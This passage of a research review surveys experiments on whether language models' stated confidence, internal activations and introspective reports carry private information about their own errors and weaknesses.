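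Confidence that models state without special training may reflect their readiness to commit to an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or write "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer options' probabilities could explain, the rest still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness. Consistency comes from those same probabilities, so a model's readiness to commit can't be just consistency.

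It isn't clear how far the findings of Yax and colleagues extend. Their models were small, compressed and limited to picking an option without reasoning. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers to the same problem more alike, which would make consistency a worse guide to hard problems. RLCR's calibration was also much worse on new tasks than on its training task. This could be another case of a model learning to track its accuracy only on tasks close to its training, but the RLCR experiments didn't compare confidence with consistency.

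### Whether firm errors are detectable from inside

Yax and colleagues also explain why consistency tracking might carry over to new subjects when accuracy tracking doesn't. A model can check an answer only against what it already believes. Its training text contains mistakes, so it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and both may produce the same internal signal. They conclude that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside". They also argue informally that a finite system has no room for a complete description of both its knowledge and that description. This may rule out perfect self-knowledge, but a model could still have a rough but useful estimate of which beliefs are doubtful.

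The main argument is clearly right about one kind of error. Suppose every document in the training data gives the same wrong year for a woman's birth, and nothing else in the data bears on it. Training would have produced exactly the same network if that year had been correct, so no probe could find the error.

But models also give consistent wrong answers for other reasons. They might misread a table, miscalculate or rely on a misleading association. A false belief can also conflict with other things the model has learned. These errors might leave traces, and researchers have looked for those traces in several experiments.

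The most direct test used questions about company accounts from a dataset called FinQA. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answer the questions, then drew eight more answers to each one. When all eight agreed with the original answer, it was still wrong about 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Wang compared a linear probe with the best single signal from the output, such as token probabilities or the model's own true-or-false judgment of its answer.

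| Model | AUROC among unanimous answers: best output signal | AUROC among unanimous answers: probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.76 |

So these models' activations did contain information about firm errors that was mostly missing from their output probabilities. But the advantage is smaller than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest, because in a pilot test a probe on a network with random parameters reached about 0.63 from surface features of the text alone. The probes also did poorly when Wang trained them on one financial dataset and tested them on another, which fits Yax and colleagues' finding that accuracy tracking is local. The company's figures were in the prompt, and in the most common errors the model found the right numbers but calculated the wrong result. These errors were therefore mistakes in using information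 rather than false beliefs from training.

Tan and colleagues' work on consistent errors is closer to the case in dispute, because the models answered trivia and science questions from memory. A probe trained on one subject and tested on the other still detected consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79. Some internal sign of consistent errors therefore transfers, at least between two sets of short factual questions.

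False answers based on a strong association are harder to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model writing that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with his name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the network and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted an error as association-driven if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, probes separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for errors that didn't depend much on the name. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.49 for the association-driven errors, about the same as chance.

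Refusal training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained one model to refuse questions where its errors didn't depend on the name, and it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. Another model, trained to refuse questions where its errors were driven by associations, refused only 33% of new ones. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, not whether that information is true. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the activations may carry a weak signal of truth.

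Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created false beliefs in a model on purpose, so they knew which ones were false. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented documents that supported 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then trained probes to separate true claims from false ones and tested them on claims about subjects left out of the probes' training. The probes identified most of the false claims, including blatant ones such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but failed on the most plausible ones. They classified as true all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, and three of five false claims about slightly earlier events.

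This suggests that a false belief is easier to detect when it conflicts with the rest of what a model has learned. A linear probe may not detect one that is isolated and plausible. Even the successful detections call for some caution, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have responded to those words.

A model can also be steadily wrong without holding a firm belief. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked two models the same questions in many wordings. Of the questions a model first got wrong, it got 36% wrong in every wording without ever expressing doubt. When the researchers told the model it could write "I don't know" if it was uncertain, that share fell to 4%, because the model expressed doubt at least once on most of the others. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half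 of the errors that remained. Signals from inside the network found persistent errors better than the models' words did. However, an error counts as persistent even if the wrong answer changes between wordings, so these errors aren't all consistent in Yax and colleagues' sense.

Using a model's activations may improve error detection only slightly overall, even when firm errors leave traces in them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found that adding activations to the combined information from a model's output raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. Those are averages over all answers, though, and in the FinQA experiment the probe's advantage was largest among answers on which the samples all agreed.

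A second model may help detect errors that a model can't detect in itself. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. When they combined a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with one on Qwen2.5-14B as it processed Llama's answers, the AUROC for detecting Llama's consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

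## Whether a model's confidence draws on access to itself

A trained model may base its stated confidence on its own internal state or, as Kadavath and colleagues worried, only on an estimate of how hard the question is in general, which an outsider could make just as well. On familiar questions, such an estimate can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 800 questions that most models find easy and 20% of 200 that most find hard. If it states 90% confidence on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones, its confidence matches its results. But suppose the easy questions include 100 about chemistry, which its training data barely covered, and it gets only 30 of those right. On chemistry, its confidence is then 90% and its accuracy 30%. To avoid this, the confidence has to depend on something particular to this model, either its past results in chemistry or a signal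 inside the network that it lacks the answer. Developers have past results only for subjects they have tested, so on new subjects the confidence would have to depend on the internal signal.

### Privileged access and how to test for it

People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, while others have to go by their expression or what they say. Philosophers call this privileged access. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, define a strict version for language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

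1. An observer who knows only the model's input and output text can't reliably work out the quantity.
2. The model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it.

The usual test compares a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model given the same evidence. If the first model does better, it may be using information that the second lacks. But a much stronger second model might predict better even if the first has some access to itself, and a very different one might do worse only because it has learned different things.

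Answer spread is a borderline case, because an outsider can measure it by asking the model the same question twenty times. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than any process available to a third party that takes no more computation. By this standard, a model that could report its spread after a single answer would be introspecting, unless an outsider could predict the spread as reliably from the question with no more computation.

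### Models that predict their own behavior

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an influential version of this test in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models to predict simple properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They then fine-tuned other models on the same facts about the first model's behavior. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage was mostly limited to simple tasks. A newer benchmark, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), also reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would behave.

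A model could make such predictions by starting to compute its answer and reading off the second character. Another network would compute a different answer, so this still counts as privileged access. But computing an answer in advance doesn't reveal whether the answer is right, so these results are only indirect evidence about confidence.

Models also predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in a test of 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The difference

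$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

gives a model's preference for the first sentence, $S_1$, over the second, $S_2$, in terms of the probabilities it assigns to them. The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better. If models can introspect, a model's answers in words should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near twin.

Song and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and was no higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result. These results bear more directly on uncertainty than Binder and colleagues' do, because sentence probabilities are calculated from the same token probabilities that researchers use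 to measure confidence. However, Song and colleagues didn't train the models to report anything, so their results don't show what a model could learn to report.

Training seems to make a difference. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features encode, how their activations affect one another, and which input tokens influence their output. They used interpretability tools to produce the correct descriptions for training. After tens of thousands of examples, a model generally explained itself better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. The method is similar to training on graded answers, but it teaches a model to describe how it computes an answer rather than to judge whether the answer is right.

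Another apparent success has a simpler explanation. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens from a model's probabilities. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred its own temperature, which they consider a minimal example of introspection. When Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, regardless of the setting. Each model was also no better at judging its own temperature than other models were at judging it. This is weak evidence about confidence, though, because the program normally applies the temperature after the network has finished its computation, while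 a model's doubt about an answer could well affect the computation itself.

### Detecting inserted concepts

Another approach is to change a model's activations and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern of activations associated with a concept while the model processed a prompt. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. In one response to an injection of "poetry", the model described a sense of something arriving from outside and suggested it was about language or poetry. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and almost never reported an injection when there wasn't one.

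The injection doesn't change the text, so an observer who reads only the prompt can't know about it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this satisfies the requirement of privileged access, but they argue that introspection in the strong sense also needs second-order computation, meaning that the network must represent something about its own representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could detect injections without second-order computation.

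Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a concept injected into their activations from other unusual conditions. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were injection and no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual, but add that models could probably learn to distinguish injections from prompt manipulation with training.

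They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels based on their own activations. One of these is relevant to uncertainty because it involved conflicting beliefs. For example, a model that has stored Paris as the capital of France reads a text that gives Rome instead, and the label shows how strongly its activations favor one of the two. There were three possible labels for the strength of the stored belief. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%, while simple classifiers that saw only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 57% of the time. The labels could therefore be predicted at least as well from the names alone, perhaps because the names show how common the subject is. A confidence report could likewise depend on how familiar the names in a question are.

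Second-order computation matters less for confidence than for the broader debate about introspection. A reader deciding whether to trust an answer needs only an accurate figure, which a network could produce by turning some internal trace of doubt directly into "60%". The gaslight result is still a concern, because a model that reacts to anything unusual might lower its confidence when a question is strangely worded, even if it knows the answer.

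### What carries the reports inside the network

Several studies from August to November 2026 looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked three small open models to identify the place. The models were right in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best, which somewhat inflated these figures.

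The researchers traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the units that make up the network's attention layers. In the middle of the network, 32 "gate" heads affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which location it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model reported fewer changes, even when the router heads still carried the location.

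Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a much larger gap between the information inside models and what they report. He altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Yet probes detected the changes with 95.8% and 75% accuracy in the two models he probed, and a model fine-tuned to report the changes did so almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence in that answer after a real change (AUROC 0.647). This is the most direct link in these experiments between an internal disturbance and stated confidence, though it occurred in only one model.

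A model may also need little access to itself to succeed at such tasks. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B processed them, using versions of the model saved at different points in pretraining. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. The same probe setup was well above chance even on an untrained network with random parameters. Strong injections leave a trace that is very easy to read, and there may be no comparable trace when a model recalls a wrong date. The large effect of the injection layer may also help explain why Zou and Ferrara got such different results.

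The most useful of these studies for judging a trained report is *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for features such as a washing machine's price and noise, and the study never trained the model to describe those weights. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its descriptions correlated at only about 0.25 with its own choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

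The researchers then compared the parts of the trained network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for describing. The average similarity between the two was 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. Further experiments suggest that the network has to store preferences early enough for the parts that put things into words to use them. Developers could similarly check whether a model states its confidence with the same parts of the network that it uses to recall the answer, since it would not need those parts to estimate difficulty as an outsider would.

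### Do a model's activations reveal more about its own errors?

These experiments concern behavior, settings, preferences or artificial changes to activations. They show that models sometimes have privileged access to something about themselves and that training can improve their reports. Because they don't test models on their own errors, they can't show that a network contains private information about whether its answers are right.

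Kapoor and colleagues found that one model could predict another's errors better than the other model could, which seemed to count against a model having privileged access to itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide privileged access. They trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each read a question, to predict whether that model or another would answer correctly. Across all the questions, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than another model's activations did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict another model's success well by predicting the success of the model it was reading.

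The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own activations now did better on factual questions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage first appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from recalling stored facts.

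This is good evidence that a model has some privileged information about its factual errors, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. On these questions, any information in the other model's activations about its own success misleads the outside probe, so the probe looks worse than it would in normal use. Even so, this could happen only if activations contain information about a particular model's success. The probes also did much worse on these questions than on the full set. Because they read activations directly, the result doesn't show that a model can put this information into words.

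### Stated confidence in frontier models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. On the factual benchmarks, the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

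The researchers then compared models in pairs. If one model is confident about a question and another isn't, the first should be more likely to get it right. They found a very small effect, but it disappeared once they controlled for differences in overall accuracy. Such differences can produce the effect without any self-knowledge. If one model is both stronger and more confident than another, then on questions of medium difficulty it will tend to be confident and answer correctly, while the other is not confident and answers incorrectly, even if both use the same estimate of difficulty.

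Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when a reasoning model was paired with one that didn't reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it. Attempting the problem can give a user useful information, but Moran and Whiting exclude it because they want to know whether a model can assess its ability without making an attempt.

Their test was demanding because the models had to judge themselves before answering, with a single yes or no and no training in the task. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier based on surface features of the reasoning behind these judgments predicted success better than the judgments did, so the final yes or no left out some useful information. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models could act on their confidence instead of reporting it, and found that frontier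 models released since early 2024 can do this to a limited extent. Their token probabilities suggest an internal signal that they could be using.

### Weaknesses particular to one model

The study closest to the chemistry example tested models that process images as well as text. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (November 2026), Kim and Moon asked 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones to predict their accuracy on kinds of task such as counting objects, reading text and judging depth. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and got 87% right, but the kind of task for which it predicted its lowest accuracy was one of its best, at 94%. Given two kinds of task, an open model's predictions identified the one it did worse on only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time.

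Kim and Moon then controlled for the difficulty that models share. For each kind of task, they calculated how much better or worse a model did than the other models' results would suggest, and did the same for its predictions. These two differences are uncorrelated if the predictions reflect only shared difficulty. The table gives averages for the open models.

| Signal | Correlation with the model's own strengths and weaknesses |
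|---|---|
| Accuracy predicted before answering | 0.12 |
| Confidence stated after each answer | 0.13 |
| Probability of its own answers, five questions per task | 0.26 |
| Probability of its own answers, all questions | 0.36 |
| Other models' answer probabilities, five questions per task | −0.01 |

The probabilities a model assigned to its answers therefore contained information about its particular weaknesses that other models' probabilities did not. The researchers could obtain this information without knowing the correct answers. But the models expressed little of it in words, even right after answering. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlation was 0.46 for answer probabilities, using five questions per task, and −0.03 for its predictions.

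Kim and Moon also trained three of the open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of training. The models learned their overall accuracy to within about two percentage points, but not which tasks were hard for them in particular. A model trained on another model's accuracy learned the wrong overall level, but it could tell hard tasks from easy ones about as well as a model trained on its own.

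The predictions still became more useful after training. The researchers simulated a model handing tasks to a stronger system, starting with those it predicted it would do worst on, and scored the order from 0 (random) to 1 (the best possible). Training on their own accuracy raised the three models' average score from 0.10 to 0.59, and training on another model's accuracy raised it to 0.49. Ranking tasks by other models' average results worked better than either, scoring 0.84 for the open models as a group. Kim and Moon didn't report the same comparison for answer probabilities.

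Other models' results can't help where a model's weaknesses are unusual, as in the chemistry example. When Kim and Moon looked only at pairs in which the task that was harder for the model was easier for most models, the three trained models picked the right task 39% to 63% of the time, which is around chance.
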